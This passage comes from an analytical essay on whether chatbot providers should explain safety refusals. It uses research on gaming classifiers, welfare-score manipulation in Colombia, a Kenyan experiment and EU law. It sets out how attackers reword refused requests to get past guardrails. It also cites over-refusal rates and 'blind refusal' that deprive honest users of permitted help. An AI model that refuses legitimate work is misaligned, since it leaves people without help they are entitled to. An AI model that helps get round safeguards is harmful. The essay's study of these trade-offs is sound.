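The first term is the share of people the firm misjudges when they respond to their estimate of the classifier, and the second is the share it misjudges when they respond to the classifier itself.

In the school example, suppose the school uses the robust cutoff of 100 books but keeps it secret, and parents believe it is 80. Families with between 60 and 80 books buy enough to reach 80. Families with between 80 and 100 think they already qualify and buy nothing. The school rejects both groups, although all their children would have done well. Its error rate rises from zero to 20%, so the price of opacity is 20 percentage points. Only 10% of applicants start with between 80 and 100 books, the range where the parents' belief is wrong. The error rate rises by twice that much because the families who buy books to reach 80 move into the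 same range.

Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose decision depends on whether they respond to f or to f̂ the enlargement set, E. The firm accepts everyone in this set if the classifier is public and rejects them if it is secret. They prove that the price of opacity is certain to be positive if

$$\Pr(x \in E) > 2\,\text{err}(f, f).$$

This is because secrecy can correct a mistake only for people the public classifier would have wrongly accepted, and they make up at most err(f, f) of the population. If the enlargement set is more than twice that size, more than half the people in it are qualified, so secrecy creates more errors than it fixes. When this condition doesn't hold, the price can be negative, meaning secrecy helps.

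The researchers then simulated this in an artificial population. The price of opacity was about 0.5 when each person had seen only a few decisions, and it levelled off at about 0.3 once they had seen around 100. They also used 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, treating the site's own risk ratings as the correct decisions. There, the price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions and still about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. In the first case, the classifier turned down roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved if they had known the rule. Having mostly seen rejections, one applicant changed her application and was turned down, though she would have qualified without any changes.

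These results don't show that publishing a rule is always best. A school could use the lower cutoff of 60 and hide that books matter. If nobody found out, every decision would be right and no family would waste money on books. The firm in Ghalme and colleagues' paper does badly because it chooses its rule for people who know it, but the people it classifies don't. Ghalme and colleagues show that the firm could avoid this if it knew exactly how people would respond to their own estimates of the rule, but a firm that keeps its rule secret usually can't know that.

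Their measure also treats wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances as equally bad. In their model, secrecy only turns acceptances into rejections, so it would never hurt a firm that cared only about avoiding wrongful acceptances. A provider trying to avoid helping with biological weapons is close to that position. The price of opacity is a stronger argument against secrecy for subjects where answering a request that should have been refused does little harm.

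### What happened when people learned the rules

#### A poverty score in Colombia

In the 1990s, Colombia began using a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 to decide who qualified for welfare programs. Officials interviewed families at home about their housing, utilities, education and income, and a computer program calculated the score. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance. Some time after July 1997, the central government gave the formula to municipal officials.

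In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Before 1998, the number of people showed no clear jump at the cutoff. From 1998 on, far more people scored just below it than just above, and the gap grew over time. Camacho and Conover also applied the same formula to household surveys that did not affect benefits and found no such gap, so a real change in poverty is an unlikely explanation.

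They also found about 415,000 people in families whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of other families in the same place and month. Of these, 97% scored below the cutoff, compared with about half of people in a national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighborhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. By a rough estimate, about three million people had their scores changed over the whole period, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget.

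The timing strongly suggests that releasing the formula helped people cheat, though there was no comparison group of towns that never received it. Over the same years, the public was learning that an interview alone didn't guarantee benefits, which gave politicians a new reason to lower scores. The gap at the cutoff was larger in towns with closer mayoral elections.

Officials, rather than applicants, seem to have altered many of the scores. An official with the formula and access to the records could change answers for thousands of families, none of whom needed to understand the score. Because the answers were claims, officials could lower a family's score without the family becoming poorer.

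Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept its formula secret, but Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found individuals manipulating the new system too.

#### Phone use in Kenya

An experiment in Kenya could separate the effect of knowing the formula from other changes, which the Colombian records can't do. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated lending apps that set credit limits from phone data. In some weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (roughly $10) if the app classified them as, for example, having a high income.

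The researchers randomly varied what participants knew. Some learned only what the app was trying to guess and how much they could earn. Others also saw the formula in plain language, with sliders that showed how much different behavior would pay (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, online appendix). Once participants had seen the formula for a guess, the researchers never withheld it from them later for the same guess.

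The researchers also varied the rule. A standard rule used whatever best predicted people's characteristics in ordinary weeks. A robust rule allowed for how easily people could change each behavior. To measure this, the researchers had paid participants in earlier weeks to change one behavior at a time. If a rule pays β for each unit of a behavior, and a change of size Δ costs the person ½cΔ², the person gains most by choosing

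$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{c}.$$

The estimated c was about 17 times higher for making calls than for sending texts. The standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, which should have led people to send about 11 fewer texts. It paid 0.625 cents for each call made, which should have led them to make only about one more call. The robust rule therefore cut the weight on texts to 0.107 cents but reduced the weight on calls only to 0.542 cents.

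The table shows the typical size of the errors in dollars, averaged over guesses about income, intelligence and phone activity. The average payment was about $3.

| Rule | Ordinary weeks, no incentive to game | Incentive to game, formula secret | Incentive to game, formula known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.70 | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust | $3.75 | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Revealing the formula increased the standard rule's error by 23%. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the study, reports that revealing the formula increased the robust rule's error by only 9.3%. The standard error of that estimate is 4.2 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

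Participants who had to guess what high earners do with their phones tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded. Those who saw the formula changed in the rewarded direction, making about 12 more calls and sending about 16 fewer texts. But all these changes were small enough to be due to chance, so the errors in the table are better evidence that the formula mattered.

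The robust rule did better when it was secret, contrary to what Ghalme and colleagues found in their simulations. This is probably because the two robust classifiers treat people who don't respond differently. Ghalme and colleagues' classifier sets a higher threshold, so qualified people who don't respond can fail. The Kenyan rule mostly shifted weight away from behaviors that were easy to fake, which did almost no harm in ordinary weeks. It also paid on a sliding scale, so a participant who fell a little short lost a little money instead of the whole payment.

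A chatbot provider could copy the Kenyan approach by giving less weight to wording and unchecked claims, and more to what the answer would let someone do. Guardrails that check answers already do part of this. An attacker can easily reword a request, but an answer that serves the harmful aim has to contain the harmful information in some form. The better a system judges what an answer would let someone do, the less an explanation about wording helps an attacker.

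### Free attempts and shared successes

Gaming a chatbot is easier than gaming a loan or welfare decision. Applying for a loan takes time, and an applicant who guesses the rule wrongly may have to wait months to try again. A chatbot user can reword a request within seconds, with little to lose beyond the occasional charge and the risk of a ban. In Hardt and colleagues' model, a rejected subject gives up when every accepted input costs 2 or more to reach. If changes of wording cost nothing, that limit never applies, and stricter rules on suspicious wording mainly burden people who don't know how to get past them.

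Easy retries also weaken the case for secrecy. The applicants in Ghalme and colleagues' simulations had only one chance to respond, so a near miss counted as a failure. A chatbot user who misses can try again, and a determined attacker will probably keep trying longer than someone with an ordinary question.

The second difference is that one successful attack can be enough to cause serious harm. A bank can absorb some bad loans if most of its decisions are good, so it can reasonably judge its classifier by its average error. For the most dangerous requests, a provider has to worry about the most capable attackers, and a rule that works well on average may do little to stop them. In the Kenyan experiment, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change their behavior than those at the 10th.

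Finally, attackers can share a rewording that works, and anyone who receives it only has to paste it. A bank customer can also pass on the advice to pay off some debt, but everyone who follows it still has to find the money. An explanation given to one person could therefore help thousands of others who never asked for one, much as one official in Colombia could use the formula on behalf of a whole town. In the rough sum for withholding, A would have to include all of them. But a rewording that spreads widely is also easier for the provider to find and block.

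## What honest users and auditors lose when explanations are withheld

Premise 5 of the case for withholding explanations is that the harm prevented outweighs what honest users lose. That loss is roughly U × L, where U is the number of honest users who ask what would change a refusal and L is what each of them loses without an answer. Both depend on how often models refuse harmless requests, and L also depends on what people would do with the answer.

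### What an explanation is for

Wachter and colleagues give three purposes for explaining a decision to the person it affects: to help them understand it, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what they could change to get a different result. In their bank example, the rejected applicant learns that income was the problem, can object if the bank has the wrong figure, and knows what income would have been enough.

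Users can usually understand a refusal without being told what would change it. The person with the raised liver enzyme might take a bare refusal to mean that they had asked something improper, or even that the result was alarming. Telling them in one sentence that the system blocks many questions about hazardous chemicals would correct both misunderstandings.

Contesting a refusal is often not worth the trouble. A bank customer may be able to ask for a review, but a chatbot user can usually do little more than flag a bad reply, and trying again is quicker than waiting for someone to read the flag. Contesting matters more to people whose accounts the provider has suspended, or who get the same refusal every working day. A plain reason is enough for them to start with, because someone who knows that the system refused because of a hazardous chemical can answer that they were asking about a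 blood test.

The remaining purpose is to change the outcome, which is presumably what most people want when they ask what would have been different. This purpose needs a counterfactual more than the others do, and it is also the one that attackers share. A provider that withholds counterfactuals but gives honest reasons therefore preserves much of the value for honest users, and L is only the difference between a refusal with a reason and one that also includes a suggestion. If the provider withholds reasons too, L is larger.

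Honest users may not need the most revealing kind of counterfactual either. Wachter and colleagues point out that the smallest change isn't always the most helpful, and that several varied suggestions may be better, depending on what the person can change. Someone who wants to know whether their liver is all right, for example, can accept a large change to their question.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

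Jordan's tests from August 2026 give a recent and rather high estimate of how often legitimate requests are blocked or refused. Each of the six models received 5,914 prompts from collections labelled harmless, and guardrails blocked about 9% of these for Claude Opus 5. Not counting guardrail blocks, the six models refused about 11% of the prompts outside the clearly harmful group (4,518 of 42,378). Those prompts include 1,149 controversial ones per model, some of which the models may have been right to refuse.

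These collections consist largely of prompts that look dangerous, so ordinary users see far fewer refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic's guardrail refused 0.05% of requests in real traffic. At that rate, a service with 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them, and many of the people affected would presumably be honest.

An average also doesn't show who those people are. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays never runs into a biology guardrail, but a biology student who tried Fable 5 at launch would have found it nearly useless for coursework. Security staff doing defensive work have a similar problem.

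Other mistaken refusals affect people who have a good reason to break a rule. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a paper that classifies the ways models decline requests, cites evidence of "blind refusal", in which models won't help someone evade a rule whether it is just, unjust or absurd. Such refusals harm people living under unjust rules more than people who want to dodge sensible ones.

So U may be a small share of all users and still include people who are refused constantly. For them, L is the loss of the tool for part of their work, which is much worse than the annoyance of one failed question.

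### What users think of explained refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States rated different ways of refusing. Each participant made two requests to each of four chatbots, imagining an innocent purpose for one and a malicious purpose for the other. The requests themselves looked harmless, such as asking how vaccines work. For some participants the chatbots refused only the malicious requests, and for the rest only the innocent ones. Participants rated their exchanges, 3,840 in total, on seven-point scales for helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration and other reactions.

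| Reply | What the user saw | How users rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | A short statement that the chatbot couldn't help | Worst |
| Redirection | A refusal with an offer of related, safer information | Better than a direct refusal |
| Explained refusal | A refusal with the reason for it | Slightly better than redirection, especially for transparency |
| Partial help | General information without usable details | Best of the refusals, with less than half the damage of a direct refusal on positive ratings |
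| Full help | A complete answer | Best |

None of these replies was a counterfactual explanation. Redirection comes closest because it names a different request that the chatbot would answer, like offering the café owner a message that invites real reviews. Redirection did better than a bare refusal but slightly worse than a simple reason. That fits the idea that reasons give honest users much of what they want.

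The success of partial help is harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply in which the chatbot seems cooperative but is deliberately vague and doesn't say it has held anything back. Some participants may have liked it because they didn't notice it was a refusal. Anthropic's hidden safeguard on Fable 5 worked similarly, and the company withdrew it after an outcry. Someone who gets a vague answer about their liver without knowing it is vague on purpose may be satisfied with the chatbot but worse off than if it had openly refused, because they have no reason to look elsewhere.

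Participants were also playing roles, so nobody went without information they needed. Their assigned purpose explained almost none of the variation in satisfaction, while how well the reply matched their expectations explained about 73%. But participants rated that match in the same survey, and people who are pleased with a reply tend to say it was what they expected. Participants with a malicious role reacted worse to refusals than those with an innocent one. Premise 5 concerns honest users, so the malicious group's disappointment shouldn't count toward it.

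In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied repeated refusals. They randomly assigned 599 people to a system that refused never, occasionally or often. Only some participants in the two refusing groups saw explanations. Each person rated 18 exchanges, which included correct answers, false ones and, in the refusing groups, refusals.

Explanations made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. Even with explanations, the system that refused occasionally scored slightly lower on average than the one that never did. If safety refusals work the same way, explanations are least helpful to the people who are refused most often, such as the biology student. Those people would benefit more from fewer mistaken refusals than from better explanations.

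In this experiment, though, the system refused for lack of knowledge, and the explanations were that it had found too little information or conflicting information. People have little reason to argue with that kind of refusal. They may feel accused when a harmless question is refused as dangerous, and an explanation could make that better or worse.

The participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of L. A better experiment would give people a real task that a chatbot wrongly refuses to help with, vary what they see after the refusal, and record how many finish the task, how long they take and whether the result is right. One group would need to receive counterfactuals, which both studies left out.

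### Rephrasing without help

Defenders of withholding can reply that honest users lose little because they can rephrase, and this is often true. Jordan's rewritten requests showed that models that refuse to provide usable material will usually explain the same topic. Someone who only wanted to understand the topic could probably have thought to ask for an explanation without being advised to.

An essay can't replace usable material for people who need it, such as a programmer who needs working code. Rewording a request to get an answer may also remove the fact that mattered. The person in the opening example got a useful reply about the liver enzyme by leaving out the solvent, but they had wanted to know whether the solvent could explain the result. A general answer might list common causes and never mention exposure at work.

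Honest users who learn to leave out details will get worse answers in general, because a chatbot can't account for an illness, a job or a chemical it doesn't know about. If people with legitimate purposes stop mentioning them, the provider also loses, because the purposes users do mention become a poorer guide to what they want.

Rephrasing also costs attempts, and honest users probably give up sooner than attackers do. Say that each of a user's own rewordings has a 30% chance of working, independently of the others, and that the user gives up after two. The chance that they leave without an answer is

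$$(1 - 0.3)^2 = 0.49.$$

An honest user who makes two attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, has a 49% chance of failing both times. If the first attempt follows a suggestion that works 90% of the time, that chance falls to 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. An attacking program that makes 50 attempts, each with the same 30% chance, is almost certain to succeed without the suggestion, so the explanation hardly helps it.

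Explanations help attackers more when the safeguard is strong. If each attempt has only a 1% chance, one suggestion that works one time in five raises the program's chance of success over 50 attempts from 39% to about 51%. All these figures are invented, but they suggest that withholding explanations is hardest to justify where refusals are easy to get round, because it mostly hurts honest users and persistent attackers get through anyway.

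A user who gets a bare refusal also can't tell when to stop. If the system will never answer the request, the user may spend an hour rewording it, pay for some of the refusals and risk a ban for what looks like an attack. When some wording would work, people who write fluently or know how these systems work will find it sooner than people writing in their third language.

Users who can switch to another chatbot may lose little when one won't explain a refusal, because another may answer the question. Jordan asked nine models 60 questions, each requesting an opinion on which institution of a certain kind deserved a particular criticism. GPT-5.6 sol complied 58.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 only 3.7%. Attackers can switch too, but an employee whose company allows only one chatbot cannot.

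### What outsiders find harder to check

A single user can't always see what is wrong with a refusal. Imagine a chemistry teacher asks how to dispose of old laboratory acids and mentions that she trained in Iran. The chatbot refuses and gives the category "chemical weapons". She may conclude that it refuses everyone who asks about acids. If the explanation showed that the chatbot would have answered had she not mentioned Iran, she would have strong grounds for a complaint, and a journalist or regulator would know what to investigate.

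They would still have to check, since models can be wrong about their own decisions. A counterfactual is a lead for an auditor, not proof of bias. The auditor can test it by sending the question many times with the country and many times without it, and comparing the refusal rates.

An auditor with enough queries doesn't need the model's explanation for that test, but a good lead can save many queries. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a difference between refusal rates of 5% and 8% takes about 1,050 requests in each group, or 2,100 in all. An auditor who suspects bias but doesn't know which of 100 personal details is responsible would need about 106,000 requests to compare each detail with a common baseline, and more to guard against false alarms. Fees for refusals and bans for repeated flags make this kind of search harder for honest auditors as well as attackers.

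Explanations won't reveal every inconsistency. When Jordan put a harmless factual question on the same topic before the request for an opinion, all nine models complied less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance rate fell from 24.7% to 0.7%. So a user who starts with a factual question may be refused an opinion that the model would give to someone who asked for it directly. Neither user would be likely to guess the cause, and the model might not be able to report it either, so only repeated, controlled testing would reveal it.

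Withholding explanations also makes mistaken refusals harder to report. A provider learns less from "It wouldn't discuss my blood test" than from "It blocks any conversation that contains this kind of safety sheet". The provider depends less than an outsider does on the user knowing what triggered the refusal, because it can rerun the conversation with parts removed. But it has to notice the mistake first, and a user who thinks the refusal was correct won't report it.

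### When European law requires reasons

European law already requires explanations for some automated decisions. Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people facing such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

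In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that this did not amount to a binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. The credit company, Dun & Bradstreet, later gave her a score suggesting very good credit, and told her only that it had weighted certain data about her equally.

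The court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Austrian court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different personal data would have led to a different result, but the judgment doesn't require one.

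Dun & Bradstreet had claimed that a trade secret excused it from saying more. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company making such a claim must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The GDPR does not allow a national law that normally denies access whenever a trade secret is at risk. This review procedure could be a useful model for safety decisions, since a provider can keep a detail from its users and still let an independent body check it.

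An ordinary chatbot refusal probably falls outside these rules. It is usually automated, and a request tied to an account may well count as personal data, but declining to answer a question seldom has legal or comparable effects. The regulation's examples of decisions with such effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. An applicant has a right to an explanation if a chatbot rejects their loan application, but a user almost certainly has no such right if it won't discuss a solvent. Suspending an account might qualify if someone's livelihood depended on it.

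#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The organisation using the system must provide them. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including systems used in hiring, education and credit scoring. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

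Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that the GDPR right therefore takes precedence wherever both would apply. Article 86 could still cover cases where a human makes the final decision with an AI system's help, because the GDPR right concerns fully automated decisions.

Article 86 formally applies now. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026 when the EU amended the Act that July, and Article 86 isn't among the provisions with a later date. But the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Since the right in Article 86 depends on that classification, it arguably has little practical effect before then. Systems already in use on that date are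 mostly exempt from the Act until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030.

A general chatbot's refusal is still not a decision that Article 86 covers. Article 86 would matter if, for example, an employer used a chatbot to screen job applicants and rejected someone based on its output.

#### The Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act is closer to the subject because it deals with companies enforcing content rules. It applies to hosting services, which store information at their users' request. If a host restricts a user's content because it is illegal or breaks the host's terms, the host must give the user a statement of reasons. The duty covers removing or demoting content, stopping payments, and suspending the service or the user's account.

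Article 17 requires the statement to set out the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the law or contract term the host relied on, why the content breaks it, and how the user can seek redress. The statement must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, but it doesn't have to give a counterfactual, meaning an edit that would have made the content acceptable.

Article 17 doesn't seem to cover an ordinary refusal, because a chatbot that declines to write something hasn't removed or demoted anything the user stored. That would be true even if storing users' conversations made the provider a host, which is debatable. The article could more plausibly apply if the provider suspended an account or took down a custom chatbot that a user had published.

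Article 17 also exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, or spam, from the requirement to give reasons. Spammers are the standard example of people who game a classifier. The exception depends on what the sender has already done, so other users keep their right to an explanation. A chatbot provider could likewise stop explaining refusals to accounts that repeatedly probe a safeguard.

### When the law requires silence

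Banking law, by contrast, provides a precedent for withholding explanations. Banks must report transactions that they suspect involve money laundering, and the law forbids them to warn the customer. In the United States, a bank that has reported a transaction may not tell anyone involved in it. The EU's anti-money-laundering directive also forbids telling the customer that an analysis is under way or may follow. In Britain, tipping someone off can lead to two years in prison if it is likely to harm an investigation.

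Many countries restrict what banks can tell customers about suspicious activity reports, because a suspect who learns of a report can move the money, destroy evidence or leave the country before investigators act. When a bank delays an honest customer's payment because of a report, it may be unable to say why, and the customer may never find out that the transfer had looked suspicious. Lawmakers have accepted this harm to honest customers, which shows that withholding an explanation from everyone can be reasonable when warning a few people would do enough harm.

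But the bank stays silent so that the customer doesn't learn the authorities may be looking at them. A chatbot user already knows about the refusal and can immediately try again, and in most cases there is no investigation that an explanation could spoil. A closer parallel is a provider that has reported a user to the police over an apparent plan to build a weapon. The provider would have good reason to keep quiet about the report, whether or not it explained the refusal.

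Under the banking rule, the report also goes to a public authority, and legislation sets the limits on what the customer may learn. But a chatbot provider that withholds an explanation on its own initiative decides by itself that the danger justifies withholding it, and there may be nobody outside the company who can check whether the refusal was right.

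## How much of an explanation to give

A provider can choose how much to tell users about a refusal, from nothing to a full counterfactual explanation, and some options help honest users far more than they help attackers. If someone asks a chatbot for the answer key to a textbook, as in the earlier example, the chatbot could reply in at least six ways.

| Reply | Example | What an honest user gains | What an attacker gains |
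|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I won't help with that." | Knows to look elsewhere | One verdict |
| The rule | "I don't give out answer keys." | Knows what the problem was and can object | Little, if the rule is already public |
| A safe alternative | "I can work through a similar exercise with you." | Often most of what they wanted | Nothing harmful |
| A condition that someone checks | "Teachers with a verified school account can get the key." | The full answer, if they qualify | Has to get hold of a teacher's account |
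| Examples far from the boundary | "I'd explain one exercise, but I wouldn't list every answer in the book." | A rough idea of what will work | The same rough idea |
| A tested minimal edit | "I'd have answered if you had asked for one chapter at a time." | A request that works | A request that works |

The replies are listed roughly from least to most revealing. Offering a safe alternative can reveal less about the decision boundary than naming the rule. A condition that someone checks can be completely public without helping anyone who fails the check.

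Naming the rule behind a refusal tells attackers little if they can already read the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company publishes its rules because AI systems need a "clear public framework". A chatbot that names a published rule reveals only which one it applied, though this still gives some help to an attacker whose request might have broken several. If eight rules were equally likely, the name would give the attacker as much information as three yes-or-no answers. But a published rule doesn't give the exact boundary, and OpenAI notes that the public version of its rules may not include every detail.

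A safe alternative changes the substance of the request, so it does little for honest users who need exactly what the chatbot refused. A teacher with 30 papers to mark, for example, gets little from a similar exercise. But the provider can check the alternative before offering it, because nothing bad happens if the chatbot answers it.

A chatbot can safely reveal that it would help a teacher if a school has to confirm that the user is one. Without that check, anyone could claim to be a teacher. But checking requires honest users to give up some privacy, and a parent who teaches at home may have no school to vouch for them. Attackers can also steal accounts, and some verified people will have bad intentions, so a check that is good enough for an answer key may not be good enough for information about a dangerous pathogen.

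### Keeping examples away from the boundary

A decision-maker can also publish sample decisions but leave out those near the decision boundary, an approach called margin-distancing. Yan and Zhang (2022) studied it in *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation*, with institutions such as banks in mind. A bank might release anonymous past applications and their results so that new applicants can see roughly what it wants.

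Suppose a bank scores applicants from 0 to 1 and accepts everyone at or above a secret threshold. (A high score is good here, unlike the risk score in the earlier example.) Let x⁻ be the highest score among the published rejections and x⁺ the lowest among the published acceptances. The threshold must lie somewhere between them, and applicants consider every position in that range equally likely. An applicant whose true score is x, also in that range, thinks about faking a higher score x′. The chance that this turns a rejection into an acceptance is

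$$\pi(x, x') = \frac{\min(x', x^{+}) - x}{x^{+} - x^{-}}.$$

To get the fraction, take the range where the threshold could be and divide the width of the part where faking would make the difference by the width of the whole range.

Suppose an applicant scores 0.50 but could fake a score of 0.55. If the bank has published a rejection at 0.45 and an acceptance at 0.55, the chance that faking turns a rejection into an acceptance is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. If the nearest published examples are at 0.2 and 0.8, the chance is 0.05/0.60, or about 0.08. An applicant who cheats only when the chance is above 20% would cheat in the first case but not in the second. To deter this applicant, the bank needs a gap of at least 0.05/0.2, or 0.25, between its two nearest examples.

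A counterfactual tells a rejected applicant a score that succeeds, so x⁺ equals x′. The applicant already knows that their own score failed, so x⁻ equals x. The top and bottom of the fraction are then the same, and the chance is 1. Yan and Zhang conclude that releasing counterfactuals is a "non-starter" if the decision-maker has to prevent gaming.

This is true of a distant counterfactual too, as long as the applicant can reach it. Yan and Zhang assume that people can fake only limited changes, since otherwise everyone would copy a successful application. A chatbot user has no such limit and can paste in any example the provider publishes. But the user gets the answer to that example, which may be useless to them. An example is therefore far enough from the boundary when its answer wouldn't serve a harmful aim, even if its wording is similar to a refused request.

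#### When withholding more examples backfires

Withholding an example can make some people more confident that gaming will work. Suppose the bank had also published an acceptance at 0.52. The applicant at 0.50 would then think they probably qualified already, and would put the chance that faking 0.55 makes a difference at 0.02/0.07, or about 0.29. Withholding that example raises the chance to 0.5. The bank still benefits overall in this simple case, because the highest chance any applicant would give a 0.05 change of making a difference falls from about 0.71 to 0.5.

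Yan and Zhang proved that withholding more examples never raises this highest chance if the boundary is flat and passes through the center of the data, the possible applicants cover a whole sphere around that center, and people consider every such boundary equally likely. They also showed that withholding more examples can raise the highest chance if the applicants don't cover the sphere, or if people think some boundaries are more likely than others. If the boundary doesn't have to pass through the center, in some cases the highest chance never falls below one in three, however many examples the bank withholds.

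Even when all three conditions hold, margin-distancing works less well when there are many features. With enough of them, the best-placed applicant stays almost certain that a small change will work unless the bank withholds nearly everything. This result may not apply to chatbots, even though a text has a huge number of features, because the proof assumes that the bank publishes every possible example outside the withheld zone, while a chatbot provider would publish a few dozen.

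These failures are worst cases, and Yan and Zhang's experiments were more encouraging. With a linear classifier and data on credit card customers, withholding a small share of the examples made people less certain, and withholding more made little further difference. With small neural networks and another credit dataset, some people could still be very certain if they knew exactly how the bank had trained its network. When they had to guess the training settings as well, withholding examples reduced their certainty.

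A chatbot provider could try something similar by publishing only sample requests that its guardrail scores as clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable. This would most hurt people with borderline requests, who need examples most. Yan and Zhang found that margin-distancing withheld more explanations from some groups than others, because those groups had more members near the boundary.

### When a failed attempt costs nothing

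Yan and Zhang assume that people won't try a change whose chance of success is too low, because making the change costs something. If success is worth V to an attacker and each attempt costs c, the attacker tries when

$$\pi V > c.$$

With published examples at 0.45 and 0.55, π is 0.5, so the attacker tries if success is worth more than twice the cost of an attempt, c. With examples at 0.2 and 0.8, π is one in twelve, so success has to be worth more than twelve times the cost. That may well deter a loan applicant, but for a chatbot user c is close to zero, so almost any chance is worth taking. Keeping examples away from the boundary therefore slows attackers on a chatbot but doesn't stop them.

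Providers can make repeated attempts more expensive by banning accounts. Suppose that one flagged attempt in ten gets the account banned, and that a new account costs $20. Each flagged attempt then costs $2 on average. If each attempt has a one-in-twelve chance of success, getting an answer costs $24 on average, and attackers who value it at less than that will give up. If the chance is one in two, the average cost falls to $4, and only those who value the answer at less than $4 will give up. These made-up prices would put off someone who is merely curious, but not someone planning a mass killing, who would presumably pay far more.

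Penalties also fall on honest users whom a guardrail wrongly flags. A biology student could collect dozens of flags in a week of coursework. Penalizing a pattern, such as an account that keeps rewording the same dangerous request, would be fairer than counting flags.

A limit on attempts works even against people who don't care about the cost. The table extends the earlier example of an explanation that raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2% per attempt, again treating attempts as independent.

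| Attempts allowed | Success without explanation | Success with explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 points |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 2.9 points |
| 50 | 39.5% | 63.6% | 24.1 points |
| 500 | 99.3% | nearly 100% | 0.7 points |

The difference peaks at about 25 points after around 70 attempts. Explaining more is therefore less risky for a provider that can limit attackers to a handful of attempts than for one that allows 50.

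The provider could limit explanations instead of attempts. A user with one wrongly refused question needs only one explanation, but copying a classifier takes hundreds. Attackers can easily avoid either limit by opening more accounts, though, as Aïvodji and colleagues pointed out about extraction. The limits are only effective if accounts are hard to get, which verified access can ensure. A biologist vouched for by a laboratory can't easily replace a banned account and has a reason to follow the rules. The provider could give such people more detailed explanations than it gives anonymous users.

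### Recommending a change that works

An explanation can also harm the person who receives it. For example, a driver might pay $1,000 a year for car insurance, and the insurer's simplified account of its pricing might imply that a $150 tracking device would cut the premium by $200. If the driver buys the device and the real pricing model takes off only $100, the driver ends up $50 worse off. The driver would not have bought the device if the insurer had stated that the premium with it would be $900.

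Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, study how to avoid this. Let g be the real pricing model and f the simplified version the customer sees. If x is the customer's present situation and x′ is any change that would really lower the price, then f is safe for every customer only if

$$f(x) - f(x') \le g(x) - g(x').$$

The simplified version must never exaggerate the saving. The paper shows that this is necessary for safety, but not that it is enough.

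Vo and colleagues recommend a different kind of explanation, which names one change and gives the true result of making it. Counterfactual explanations are one example, but the change doesn't have to be minimal. Customers can compare the saving with the cost and ignore the recommendation if it isn't worthwhile, so it never leaves them worse off. Vo and colleagues also prove that, if customers respond this way, recommendations can lead each customer to any choice that other explanations could produce without harming that customer.

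In one experiment, 100 simulated customers responded to explanations of a simple pricing formula. Explanations from LIME, one of the tools in the earlier extraction attack, led 95% of them to make changes that left them worse off. Explanations based on a Taylor expansion, a mathematical approximation, did the same to 49%. Recommended changes left none of them worse off, even though the researchers picked the changes at random.

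The insurer can also benefit if it chooses the recommendations and the pricing model together. In a test on German credit data, this approach had an F1 score of 0.90, while three versions that used standard counterfactuals scored between 0.84 and 0.86. F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The simulated applicants followed 84% of the jointly designed recommendations and all of the standard ones.

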